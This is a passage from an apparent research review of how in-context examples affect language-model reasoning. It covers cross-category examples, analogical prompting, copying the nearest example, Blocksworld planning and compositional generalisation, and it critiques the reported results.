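| GSM8K | −2.4 to −0.4 | −1.2 to +0.2 | −0.1 to +0.5 |

The smallest model got all its worst results with the search method that matches words instead of meaning. With the other two methods, it never lost more than 6 points on these three benchmarks. The pattern by size still holds, since the 27B model gained on Logical Deduction with every source and every method.

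Some of the other gains are less certain. On AR-LSAT, a set of law-school admission questions, examples from the logic benchmark FOLIO appear to raise the 27B model's score by 2.2 to 6.1 points. But the score without examples, which should be the same in every comparison, is 34.8% in this one and about 40% in the others. Relative to 40%, the change ranges from −3 to +1 points.

Liu and colleagues argue that the examples repair the model's reasoning by showing it a chain of inferences with the structure it needs. They looked at questions that the 27B model got right only with examples, and sorted the questions and examples by the structure of their inference chains. However, the search methods mostly returned examples with a few structures, so a match between a question and its example may be a coincidence.

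The GSM8K examples, which are arithmetic word problems, are also evidence against this account. They raised the 27B model's score on Logical Deduction by 7.0 to 11.7 points, while examples from ProofWriter, a benchmark of deductive proofs, raised it by 9.3 to 12.3. If arithmetic helps nearly as much as logic, most of the gain probably comes from something the two kinds of example share, such as the length and care of a worked solution. The study didn't test examples from the target benchmark, so it can't show how much examples from the right category would have added.

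### Why the two trends point in opposite directions

The smallest model in the cross-task study gained the most in both relative and absolute terms, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the difference. The absolute gains were 19.7 points for the smallest model and 8.9 and 2.2 points for the others.

A likelier reason is that the models differed in what they could do without examples. The LLaMA-2 models often failed to answer in the required form, and one example of almost any kind fixed much of that. Liu and colleagues told every model, with or without examples, to end with a line beginning "Final answer:", so their small models had less to gain from seeing the format.

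The tasks also differ. The targets in the cross-task study need only a label or an option letter, and a small model can pick up the form of a label from one example. In the 2026 study, the models write out steps first. An example's steps may distract a small model or lead a large one to include a step it would otherwise have skipped. Additional examples made little difference to LLaMA-2 7B, but they helped the 27B Gemma model more reliably than the smaller ones. Even so, the correlation between model size and the benefit from additional examples was only about 0.21.

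Neither study varied these factors separately, so this remains a conjecture. One could check it by scoring the LLaMA-2 models only on which of the allowed options they assign the highest probability. If format explains their gains, most of the 107% should disappear.

### What an example supplies besides a method

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, used that kind of scoring and still found that examples helped. They tested models of up to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, all classification or multiple choice, with 16 examples in the prompt. They then altered the examples in various ways to see which part the models used.

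Replacing the correct answers with random ones from the same set of labels cost only 0 to 5 points. The models had evidently not learned the task from the pairing of questions and answers. Other changes did more damage:

- Replacing the example questions with random sentences from another source cost 3 to 16 points in most settings.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly.
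- Dropping the labels altogether, or keeping only the labels, left the models with about the same accuracy as no examples, or worse.

So the examples mainly showed what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them. Min and colleagues connect this to the idea that the model uses examples to locate a task it already learned in pretraining. On this view, a model that sees a review labeled "positive" recognizes the task as sentiment analysis and does the rest from memory.

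Replacing same-category examples with examples from another category removes the original category's methods, along with its typical wording and answers. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from losing the wording and answers, so a tester who attributes the whole drop to missing methods may overestimate how much the model depends on category knowledge.

The finding has limits. On financial sentiment, one model scored nearly 14 points lower with random labels than with correct ones. In the study by Chatterjee and colleagues, which used a single example from another task, random labels brought accuracy close to chance. The experiments by Min and colleagues also leave out worked solutions. They cite later work on chains of thought, in which using the steps of an unrelated problem hurt performance considerably and using wrong equations hurt it less.

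Worked examples also encourage a model to write out its steps. This effect was large for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model tested by Yasunaga and colleagues. It solved 14.8% of GSM8K problems with the bare question, 50.3% with an added instruction to think step by step, and 54.0% with five worked examples. So the instruction alone gave about nine tenths of the gain seen with the examples. The later GPT-3.5 scored about the same with all three prompts (75.0%, 75.8% and 76.7%), probably because it wrote out its steps without being asked.

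### Examples that the model writes for itself

Yasunaga and colleagues introduced analogical prompting, in which the prompt contains the test problem and an instruction to recall a few relevant problems, solve them, and then solve the original. In one of their cases, an airline crew of six receives three steak meals and three fish meals at random, and the task is to find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 first wrote three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles without replacement and solved each by multiplying two or three fractions. It then multiplied 3/6 by 2/5 and correctly answered 1/5.

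On MATH, GPT-3.5 scored 37.3% when told to write its own examples, compared with 33.9% for the step-by-step instruction alone and 34.9% for five fixed examples. The paper's explanation is that models have seen many kinds of problem in training, and the instruction to write examples gets them to recall the relevant ones. This fits the results on GSM8K, where text-davinci-003 did better with its own examples (61%) than with similar problems retrieved from the benchmark's training set (57%), while a much weaker predecessor did better with the retrieved ones (11% against 9%).

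A tester who wants to exclude a category therefore can't allow this method. Even if the prompt for the airline problem contained only geometry examples, the model would still have three probability problems in its context when it began its answer. The *Self-Demos* method has the same effect by design. It starts with examples from other subjects, has the model write five new ones closer to the test problem, and adds one or two of those to the originals. The rise from 35.1% to 37.9% on MATH therefore comes from restoring something like the missing category.

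Analogical prompting can help a tester by making some recall visible. If the model writes down a near-copy of the test problem before solving it, the tester can see that copy, but not one the model uses without writing it down. Recalled text can also be wrong. Yasunaga and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions and found that the model's own examples were irrelevant in 10, relevant but flawed in 12, and sound in the other 28.

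It isn't clear whether the examples help because they are relevant. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) changed the instruction so that GPT-3.5 wrote random examples instead of relevant ones. They tested this on three samples of 500 problems from each maths benchmark and on five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks.

| Examples the model wrote | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
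|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the test problem | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| Random, same type of problem | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| Random biology questions | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

The biology questions asked, for instance, how photosynthesis works. Qin and colleagues describe their effect on GSM8K as a boost of 4%, which is the gain over relevant examples that the model wrote itself. The study didn't test a prompt without examples, but GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% on GSM8K in the earlier paper with only the step-by-step instruction. Compared with that score, the biology questions made no difference and the relevant examples lowered accuracy.

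The harm probably came from mistakes in the examples' solutions. When Qin and colleagues checked 50 MATH examples of each kind by hand, 62% of the relevant ones had correct solutions, compared with 86% of the random maths ones. The relevant problems seem to have been harder, so GPT-3.5 got more of them wrong, and its prompt then contained those errors. Replacing the solutions with GPT-4's, which were mostly correct, raised the scores with every kind of example.

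The paper concludes from this that the accuracy of the examples matters and their relevance doesn't, but its MATH results suggest that relevance also helped once the solutions were right. With GPT-4's solutions, relevant examples gave 44.4% and random maths examples 40.0%. The difference is modest for a test of this size, and there was none on GSM8K. A reasonable reading is that a correct example from the right category helps on harder maths but didn't help GPT-3.5 on easy word problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, relevant examples did best even without corrections.

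The two papers also report different scores for the basic method. With nearly the same prompt and the same model family, GPT-3.5 scored 77.8% on GSM8K in the first paper and 71.5% in the second. OpenAI updated the model between the two, and the test samples differed. This 6-point gap between two runs of one method is larger than most of the effects in this section, so the smaller effects deserve little weight.

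### A robot arm with and without examples

In one robotics test, a prompt with many examples from other tasks did worse than a prompt with none. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators* (Kwon, Di Palo and Johns, 2024) tested GPT-4 on writing code to move a robot arm through household tasks such as opening a bottle cap or unplugging a charger. It compared a prompt containing general instructions and no solved tasks with the prompt from an earlier system, Code as Policies, which has 77 examples, mostly of simple picking and placing, and relies on ready-made movements.

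Researchers tested the Code as Policies prompt on ten tasks that its examples did not cover, adding 0, 10 or 20 new examples of other tasks. The best of these versions succeeded in 34.0% of attempts, compared with 46.0% for a prompt without any examples.

The two prompts differ in much more than their examples, so this result doesn't show that examples from other tasks hurt. The prompt without examples includes instructions for GPT-4 to plan step by step, describe the shape of the movement first and watch for collisions. Kwon and colleagues found that removing the step-by-step instructions lowered success the most. Within the Code as Policies prompt, the added examples improved performance on the new tasks.

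The sample is also small. With five attempts at each of ten tasks, 34.0% and 46.0% are 17 and 23 successes out of 50, a difference of a little over one standard error. The researchers had also tried out variations of their own prompt on five tasks, including two of these ten (opening the bottle cap and moving a pan), which gave their prompt a slight advantage.

The better-supported result is that the original 77 examples helped only with tasks similar to them. The Code as Policies prompt was nearly perfect on basic picking and placing but failed on the more complex tasks, so it scored 22.0% across all 30 tasks, compared with 57.3% for the prompt without examples.

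### Models trained to reason at length

Examples from other categories used to show a model how to reason step by step and what form its answer should take, and they cued it to a known task. Newer models write long chains of thought by default, and developers train them to give their answers in a fixed form, so they no longer need examples for the first two purposes. The cue matters less for a model that follows a plain instruction.

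This fits Cheng and colleagues' report of no consistent gain for recent strong models. In the 2026 study, too, the 27B Gemma model solved about 93% of GSM8K problems with or without examples from the logic benchmarks. Testers therefore learn little more about a strong model's performance on familiar maths by adding examples from other categories to the prompt.

The gains on Logical Deduction are the main recent exception, and they may depend on the prompt's wording. Liu and colleagues asked every model to think step by step "concisely". In the case they print, the 27B model skipped a step in its reasoning and got the wrong answer when it had no examples, but wrote that step out when it had an example from another benchmark. An instruction to be thorough might have had the same effect. They also tested Qwen3, a family of models that can reason at length, but with the same request for brevity,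 so their results don't show whether examples from another category would help a model that is free to write as much as it needs.

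## Experiments on whether models copy the examples in the prompt

Examples from other categories help mainly by showing a model what an answer should look like. An example that closely resembles the test problem can also give the model an answer to copy. Researchers have tested how often models copy that answer, how similar the example has to be for this to happen, and whether models can use the example's method instead.

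### Repeating the label of the closest example

The copying effect is a model's tendency to repeat the label of whichever prompt example most resembles the test input. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Z-ICL*, where they had open models label product reviews "great" or "terrible". One test review said that a player looked cool but wasn't worth the price, and one of the prompt examples said much the same thing. The model gave the test review the same label as that example, even when the label was switched from "great" to "terrible".

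Whether the labels were right hardly mattered when the examples were chosen at random, as Min and colleagues had also found. Random labels hurt performance much more when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the test review. The researchers then put the test review itself among the examples, with either the right or the wrong label. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, gave the same label as the copy 90.8% of the time when that label was right and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%.

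The wrong-label figures are better evidence of copying than the right-label figures. GPT-J scored about 84% on this dataset with ordinary examples, so without copying it would still have matched most of the right labels, but only about 16% of the wrong ones. The scoring method probably exaggerates the effect, though, because it compared how probable the review's text became after each label, and a review is easy to predict after a label when the prompt has already printed it after that label.

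Copying can make relevant examples worse than none. On six datasets, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 61.0% without examples and 58.5% with closely matching sentences that carried random labels. Lyu and colleagues swapped each sentence for its neighbour in the source text and replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great", so that the model could not copy a test label from the prompt. Accuracy rose to 65.8%, close to the 67.9% it reached with real labelled examples.

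Small models still copied from the prompt in 2026. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested models with 0.14 to 1.2 billion parameters on calls to software tools. When a failed call stayed in the context, the models became more likely to write it again. Its log-odds against the correct call rose by 9 to 22 nats, where each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Marking the call as failed raised the log-odds by another 2 to 4 nats instead of lowering them.

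In *Contrast Matters* (2026), models fine-tuned on prompts whose examples all resembled the target copied those examples more blindly than models fine-tuned on prompts with contrasting examples.

### How similar a worked example has to be

A worked solution gives a model more to reuse than a label does, because it contains a method as well as an answer. Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026), in *GitOfThoughts*, tested whether models reuse the method or the answer. They had built a system that saves an agent's past solutions and shows them to the agent when a new problem arrives, and they wanted to know whether this raises accuracy.

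Choosing examples from the test problem's own subject did not improve accuracy on 500 MATH problems. Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's open 7-billion-parameter model, scored 66.6% without solved examples. Showing it the three most similar of 2,000 solved training problems changed its accuracy by +1.6 points. Restricting the search to the test problem's subject changed it by −0.4 points (two problems out of 500), with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +2.8. Using three fixed examples changed it by +0.4 points. The researchers had suspected that a matching subject made an example useful, but withdrew the idea after this result. Leaving the category out of the prompt would have barely lowered this model's accuracy.

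They then varied the similarity directly. On 200 hard MATH problems, they compared accuracy with one worked example in the prompt to accuracy with none. They measured similarity with a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The score is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the tests on a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The table gives the change in accuracy in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

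| Worked example in the prompt | Similarity | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test problem itself | 1.00 | +12.0 (6.0 to 18.0) | +28.5 (22.0 to 35.0) |
| The test problem, reworded | 0.95 | +13.5 (7.0 to 20.0) | +22.5 (16.5 to 29.0) |
| Same method, different numbers | 0.72 | −4.1 (−9.7 to 1.5) | −3.6 (−8.7 to 1.5) |
| Same subject | 0.22 | −2.5 (−7.5 to 2.5) | +0.5 (−5.0 to 6.0) |
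| Unrelated | 0.12 | −2.5 (−7.0 to 2.0) | +1.0 (−4.0 to 6.0) |

The 7B model started from 53.0% and the 32B model from 57.5%, except in the same-method test, where they started from 54.6% and 60.7%. Only the near-duplicate examples helped. They also serve as a control, because their effect shows that the flat results for same-subject examples can't come from the models ignoring their prompts.

Shekar and colleagues conclude that models find the answer in a saved solution and don't learn the method. They argue that memory helps above a similarity of about 0.8, and that larger models are better at using near-copies but no better at extracting methods.

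### Whether the models failed to learn a method

The first half of that conclusion is too strong for the smaller model. Without help, it failed 94 of the 200 problems. When the prompt included the same problem and its full solution above the question, it solved a net 24 more, about a quarter of its failures. The 32B model recovered about two thirds of its failures, while a model that copied the answer from the prompt would have recovered nearly all of them.

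The sweep also changes similarity and whether the example shares the test problem's answer at the same time. The examples that scored 0.95 or above have the same answer as the test problem, while nearly all the same-method examples have a different one. The gain may therefore depend on the shared answer and not on a similarity of 0.8. Testing near-duplicates with one number changed, such as the last-digit problems for 7⁵⁰ and 7⁵¹, would separate the two effects. Counting how many wrong answers in the same-method test matched the example's answer would also help. Both models did slightly worse in that test, and copying could be the reason, though both intervals include zero.

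A more basic weakness of the null result for methods is that a 2024 model very probably encountered the methods in MATH many times in training, because they have been public since 2021. If the model can already find a last digit but makes an arithmetic mistake, another demonstration of the method won't help. This would also explain why Cheng and colleagues found that examples no longer help strong models on MATH. Testing whether a model can learn a method from its prompt requires a method that the model doesn't already use.

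Both models are also small by current standards, and neither was trained to reason at length. Shekar and colleagues say their result doesn't cover the strongest models. They also repeated an early test with a larger sample. One memory system had appeared to add 15 points in a run with 40 questions, but it added 1 point in the repeat with 98.

### Worked examples for stacking blocks

Blocksworld suits this question better, because the models of 2024 mostly failed it without help. It is a planning problem in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, used an especially simple version in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower in a given order. The solver only has to find the bottom block and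 add the others in turn.

One experiment tested three models on 261 Blocksworld problems, with towers of 3 to 20 blocks, and varied how general the worked examples in the prompt were. The most general examples use a method that works for any planning problem. After each action, they list the state of the blocks and explain why the action is allowed. A narrower set uses an algorithm that solves any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. The narrowest set covers only building one tower from blocks already on the table.

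| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Solved tower problems, answers only | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Steps for any planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| General Blocksworld algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Narrow tower-building steps | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The table in Stechly and colleagues' paper gives weak support to their claims that only the narrowest prompt kept anything near the gain in GPT-4's score, and that models match patterns instead of learning procedures from examples. The general algorithm produced about 86% of the gain from the narrow steps for GPT-4 and about 84% for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus scored 12.6 points higher with the general algorithm than with the narrow steps, a difference of about three standard errors.

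Another comparison, which the paper doesn't discuss at length, supports the same conclusion. The prompt with steps for any planning problem and the prompt with the general algorithm contain the same example problems and differ only in the written steps. Those examples start with some blocks already stacked, so their solutions aren't templates for the test problems. Changing the steps raised GPT-4's accuracy from 6.9% to 51.3% and Claude 3 Opus's from 4.6% to 37.1%. Both sets of steps show how to check that an action is legal, but only the algorithm shows how to choose one. The models evidently learned something from the procedure that they could apply to problems that began differently.

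### Taller towers

The examples showed towers of two or three blocks. The stronger evidence for pattern matching is that accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the required tower grew past that height, although the same procedure solves a tower of any height.

A model that follows the right procedure but makes occasional mistakes could also produce this result. A tower of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions, because the solver picks up and stacks every block except the bottom one. A model that gets each action right 98% of the time completes a 3-block tower (4 actions) 92% of the time and a 20-block tower (38 actions) only 46% of the time.

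Stechly and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic. They had five models solve all 118 one-digit sums, differences, products and quotients whose result is also a single digit, and every model got all of them right. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on bracketed expressions made of the same operations still fell as the expressions got longer. They infer that the models hadn't learned the procedure, since the models could do each step. But working out 3 + 5 alone is easier than finding which bracket to simplify next in an expression with 29 operations and copying the rest correctly. The test rules out errors in the operations themselves, but GPT-4 Turbo may still have lost track of the longer expressions.

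In one of their tasks, high accuracy did carry over to longer problems. The model has to track whether a coin is heads up after a series of people flip it or leave it alone. GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes with up to four people and first dropped below 90% accuracy at 31. The content of the examples mattered little. Accuracy was 98.9% when the examples had correct worked steps, 96.8% when the steps were deliberately wrong, and 95.7% with no examples and only the instruction to think step by step. On a task that asks for the last letters of a list of words, the same three prompts scored 51.1%, 48.2% and 52.5%. In both tasks, nearly all the gain came from writing out steps.

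### Newer models on Blocksworld

Results for newer models come from other sets of Blocksworld problems, many of which start with blocks already stacked. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same research group, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved 52.8% when the researchers disguised the problems with misleading names for the blocks and actions, and 37.3% when the names were random. Its accuracy also dropped quickly on 110 harder, undisguised problems.

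Later models did much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested models on eight kinds of planning problem from a 2023 competition. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, a standard planning program, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 233. On Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than one of the strongest planning programs.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the formal rules and a single solved example. They report that it solved problems whose goal tower had more than 100 blocks. On a series of problems with 4 to 220 goal blocks, it produced a valid plan about 58% of the time, and failures became common among the larger problems. The paper describes the successful plans as the shortest possible, which is inconsistent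 with its report that the model found a shortest plan for only 21% of the problems in this series.

These results contradict any claim that language models cannot plan past the size of their examples. But they don't show that Gemini 3 Pro learned to plan from the one example it saw, because Blocksworld is a textbook problem that the model had surely trained on. Bohnet and colleagues therefore rewrote the problems as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks or tables. Gemini 3 Pro still solved many of them, but it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. The familiar wording seems to help, perhaps through recall, but the model keeps much of its skill without it.

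A cleaner test of learning from the prompt uses a model that usually fails without help. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini on 50 Blocksworld problems whose shortest solutions take 16 to 18 actions. The model solved 30% on its own and 98% when given a general strategy that the researchers wrote by hand. The larger o1 solved 88% without a strategy. With strategies written by o1, o1-mini solved 56%, 50% and 32%.

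This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models find answers and never use methods, because a general strategy contains no answer to copy. The test shows that a model can follow a method given in its prompt. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can infer a method from worked examples, because the strategy describes the procedure directly. The handwritten strategy also covers only Blocksworld, so o1-mini got help specific to the category.

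### A test in which copying gives a wrong answer

In most tests, copying and following a rule lead to the same answer, so accuracy doesn't show which one a model did. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the answers differ. Each prompt defines a small invented language, in which endings on made-up words mark size and number. For example, "-il" means small, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The prompt gives an example of each ending alone and then shows three of the four combinations of size and number.

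| | One (-um) | Many (-nak) |
|---|---|---|
| Small (-il) | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| Big (-or) | zud-or-um | wug-? |

The model has to write the form for many big wugs. A model that combines the two definitions writes wug-or-nak, while one that copies the endings of the closest example, the single big zud, writes wug-or-um. The words, endings and missing combination change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorised the answer in training.

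The researchers compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the two answers. If p_r is the probability of the answer that follows the rule and p_c the probability of the copied one, then

P(copy) = p_c / (p_c + p_r) = 1 / (1 + eᵐ), where m = log p_r − log p_c.

If a model gives the correct form a probability of 0.02 and the copied form 0.06, P(copy) is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75, and m is log(1/3), or about −1.1. Neither value accounts for other answers, which the model would write 92% of the time in this example. The paper therefore also records how often the correct form ranks first among the four possible combinations, where chance is 25%, and how often the model writes the correct form without being given any options.

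Six of the 17 models had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had at most 0.30, and three were in between. The table shows some models from each group.

| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first | Correct form written unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.49 | 17% | 4% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.16 | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.10 | 83% | 57% |
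| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

The copying group consists of all five Pythia models, an older family released for research, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Yang and colleagues point out that size doesn't explain the split, since Pythia 12B copies and Qwen3 1.7B, about a seventh as large, does not. Within most families, though, larger models seem to copy less. P(copy) in the Qwen2.5 models falls from 0.86 to 0.49, 0.10 and 0.02 as size increases from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 models show the same trend.

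To test which words the answers depend on, the researchers blocked the models from using chosen words of the prompt when answering. Blocking the ending of the closest example made Pythia 2.8B prefer the correct form. Blocking the word that indicates "many" made Qwen3 8B prefer the copied form. The models that copy rely mainly on the closest example, while the others rely mainly on the question.

A model could also reach wug-or-nak by analogy, without using the definitions, since gib-il-um is to vok-il-nak as zud-or-um is to the missing form. Results from variations on the prompt make this explanation less likely. Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo-2 7B ranked the correct form first on at least 45% of prompts under every variation except the one that removed the separate definitions and left only the combined forms.

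The test covers one artificial task and models of up to 13 billion parameters, and it asks for an immediate answer. A model that writes out its steps could look up the two endings one at a time, so the same models would probably copy less with a chain of thought.

### The order in which the abilities appear

Some developers publish copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. Yang and colleagues tested these copies to see when each ability appeared. The table shows the results for OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

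| Ability | Training tokens when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Begins the answer with the new made-up word | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the first feature alone | 76 billion |
| Writes a combination that the prompt shows on another word | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the second feature alone | 338 billion |
| Relies more on the question than on the closest example | Between 336 and 630 billion |
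| Picks the missing combination from four options more often than chance | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination unaided on at least 15% of prompts | 3.6 trillion |

The model had learned all the parts of the task by about 340 billion tokens, but took over a trillion more to combine them. For most of that time it scored no better than chance, even though it had already stopped relying mainly on the nearest example, a change that accuracy alone would not have shown.

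The Pythia models may copy partly because their training stopped at about 300 billion tokens, a point at which OLMo-2 7B hadn't yet switched. But long training isn't enough by itself. Of 16 series of checkpoints, 11 never reached the accuracy threshold, and only two of the five that did, OLMo-3 and Comma, matched the order on every criterion. The order also changed when the researchers replaced word endings with short codes. OLMo-2 7B then handled the missing combination at about 140 billion tokens, well before it could reliably write the combinations it had been shown.

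The researchers also tried to produce the change deliberately. They penalised a small model for attending to the closest example, which blocked that way of copying, but the model still never wrote the correct form. They had much more success when they continued pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 3% of the text replaced by short documents containing definitions of endings followed by requests for combinations. After 50 million tokens, P(copy) had fallen from 0.82 to near zero and the model wrote the missing form on 56% of prompts.

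After similar practice, five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored at or near the maximum on the endings task, but they showed no reliable gain on other tests of combining known parts. A model can therefore stop copying in one kind of problem and keep copying in others, so a single task is weak evidence of how it uses examples in general.

### What theory predicts when the examples don't cover the query

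Every prompt in the endings task contains enough information to determine the answer, but many real prompts don't. Tong, Zeng and Zhang study what a model does when the prompt has too little information in two theory papers from 2026. Both papers treat in-context learning as working out which familiar task the examples come from. The March paper, *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, illustrates the problem with a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris and then asks about the USA. The examples fit "name the capital" and "name the largest city" equally well, but the two rules give different answers for the USA.

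By Bayes' rule, the odds between two tasks after N examples are the starting odds multiplied, for each example, by how many times more likely that example is under one task than under the other. In an invented example, a model starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the task is to name a country's capital rather than its largest city. Tokyo and Paris fit both tasks, so any number of examples like these leaves the odds at 4 to 1. If the examples are instead Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, and the model allows a 5% chance of error in each, each example divides the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19. After both, the odds are about 90 to 1 in favour of largest cities.

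The researchers prove that when each example distinguishes the right task from every rival, the gap between the ideal prediction and the right task's prediction is at most βe^(−αN), where N is the number of examples, α reflects how well the examples distinguish the right task from its closest rival, and β collects everything that doesn't depend on N. This bound shrinks exponentially as examples are added. If the examples don't distinguish the right task from some rival, α is zero and more of them don't help.

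One experiment used a task in which the model must name the sport associated with a given country. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 60.2% accuracy when the prompt contained eight examples that each named a distinctive national sport, but 20.2% when it contained eight examples in which the sport could fit the country for several reasons. Both sets of examples came from the right category, so matching the category doesn't guarantee that a prompt is informative.

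The March paper also gives a bound for a prompt z unlike any in pretraining:

loss(z) ≤ C · κ^(L²) · (largest loss on pretraining prompts).

C is a constant, κ is a number above 1 that grows with the distance between the new prompt and the familiar ones, and L measures how abruptly the loss can change on the way between them. The proof uses a polynomial to approximate the loss along a straight line from a pretraining prompt to the new one, then applies a classical inequality that limits how fast a polynomial can grow outside an interval where it is small.

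The bound is loose as a guarantee. With κ = 2, the factor is 2 when L is 1 and 512 when L is 3. Text is also made of separate words, so the points on a line between two prompts aren't prompts, and L depends on how the theory treats those points. The bound is best read as an explanation of why ambiguous examples and unfamiliar prompts make errors more likely. In the accompanying test, three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model added numbers of six to ten digits. The versions with more training on six-digit sums did better, but the differences shrank as the numbers got longer, until all three had similarly low accuracy.

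The October paper, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, considers tasks that never appeared in pretraining. In this theory, such a task starts with a probability of zero. Multiplying zero by any amount of evidence leaves zero, so no number of examples can make the ideal predictor choose it. The way around this is to split the task into K steps that are each familiar. If the examples show every step, the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step:

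error ≤ Σₖ (βₖe^(−αₖN) + εₖ), with k running over the K steps.

The term εₖ is how far the real model departs from the ideal predictor at step k. These errors add up, so a single unfamiliar step can spoil the whole chain, and a long plan has more steps where the model can fail.

The researchers trained the Llama model on six-digit sums and then asked for seven-digit ones. One plan used six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by 10 and a final combining step. Another still included seven-digit additions. The first plan gave steadier results, and the second did worse than answering directly. However, the researchers had trained the model on 10,000 examples of each operation in the first plan and none of the extra steps in the second. The result fits the theory, but practice on those particular steps would also have produced it. The researchers supplied the plans, so the experiment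 doesn't test whether a model can find a useful way to split up an unfamiliar problem, which is often the hardest part of reasoning about it.

Neither paper directly covers a category-excluded prompt, because both assume that the examples and the test problem come from the same task. By their logic, extra examples from another category could add evidence for the wrong task. LLaMA-2 13B seems to have followed the wrong task when it answered a question about financial sentiment with part-of-speech tags.

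The claim that examples can't teach a model a task it didn't learn in training has some direct support. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a 5-billion-parameter model trained in mathematics only up to fifth grade, the end of US elementary school. Its developers gave it the same solved problems written as bare equations, as ordinary prose, or with only the final answers. The examples changed how the model wrote, but none of them enabled it to do mathematics beyond that level.

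## Experiments that keep a category out of training

A model can still recall methods from its training when the prompt leaves out the problem's category, so a stricter test keeps the category out of the training data as well. If a model has never trained on last-digit problems and still finds the last digit of 7⁵⁰, it must have put the answer together from methods it learned elsewhere, rather than recalling the cycle method from those problems.

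Researchers can rarely keep a category out of the training of a leading commercial model. Retraining the model for each category would cost far too much, and developers seldom publish the training data. Filtering the test problems out of the data isn't enough, because filters miss reworded versions and leave in other problems of the same kind. Researchers therefore leave some categories out when they train small networks from scratch on artificial data, or when they continue training an existing model on problems they generate. The second method controls only the last stage of training. A few models, such as Olmo 3, come with their training data, which outsiders can search.

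### Forty-three tasks and a missing one

An early example, from before today's language models, is *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (Yang, Ganichev and colleagues, 2018), which introduced COG, a set of 44 artificial tasks. A neural network sees a short series of images containing coloured shapes and letters, reads an instruction in English, and answers with a word or by pointing. A task might ask whether the last "b" had the same colour as the circle now on the screen. Each task combines 2 to 11 steps drawn from eight kinds, such as selecting an object, reading its colour or checking whether two things are equal.

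For each task, the researchers trained ten networks on the other 43 tasks and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy averaged 85.4% on the left-out tasks, compared with 95.7% on the tasks used in training and 26.7% for guessing. The networks had evidently learned something that carried over to kinds of instructions they had not been trained on.

The 85.4% is somewhat inflated because it averages the best result among the ten networks for each task. When the researchers trained 50 networks on all the tasks, accuracy averaged 90.6% and the best network reached 93.7%, so picking the best can add several points. The more important limit is that the steps in the removed task almost certainly appear in the remaining 43 tasks, so only their combination is left out of training. COG therefore tests whether a network can recombine familiar steps. As a hint of how the networks did this, the researchers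 found that the same change in a network's internal activity turned a task about shape into the matching task about colour, for several different tasks.

### Letter puzzles for models trained from scratch

A later study that also used artificial tasks found almost no recombination. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on strings of letters. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write down each result. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end of the string. The table uses the paper's example word.

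| Use | Operations | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rotate, rotate | APPLE → NCCYR → APPLE |
| Training | Rotate, shift | APPLE → NCCYR → CCYRN |
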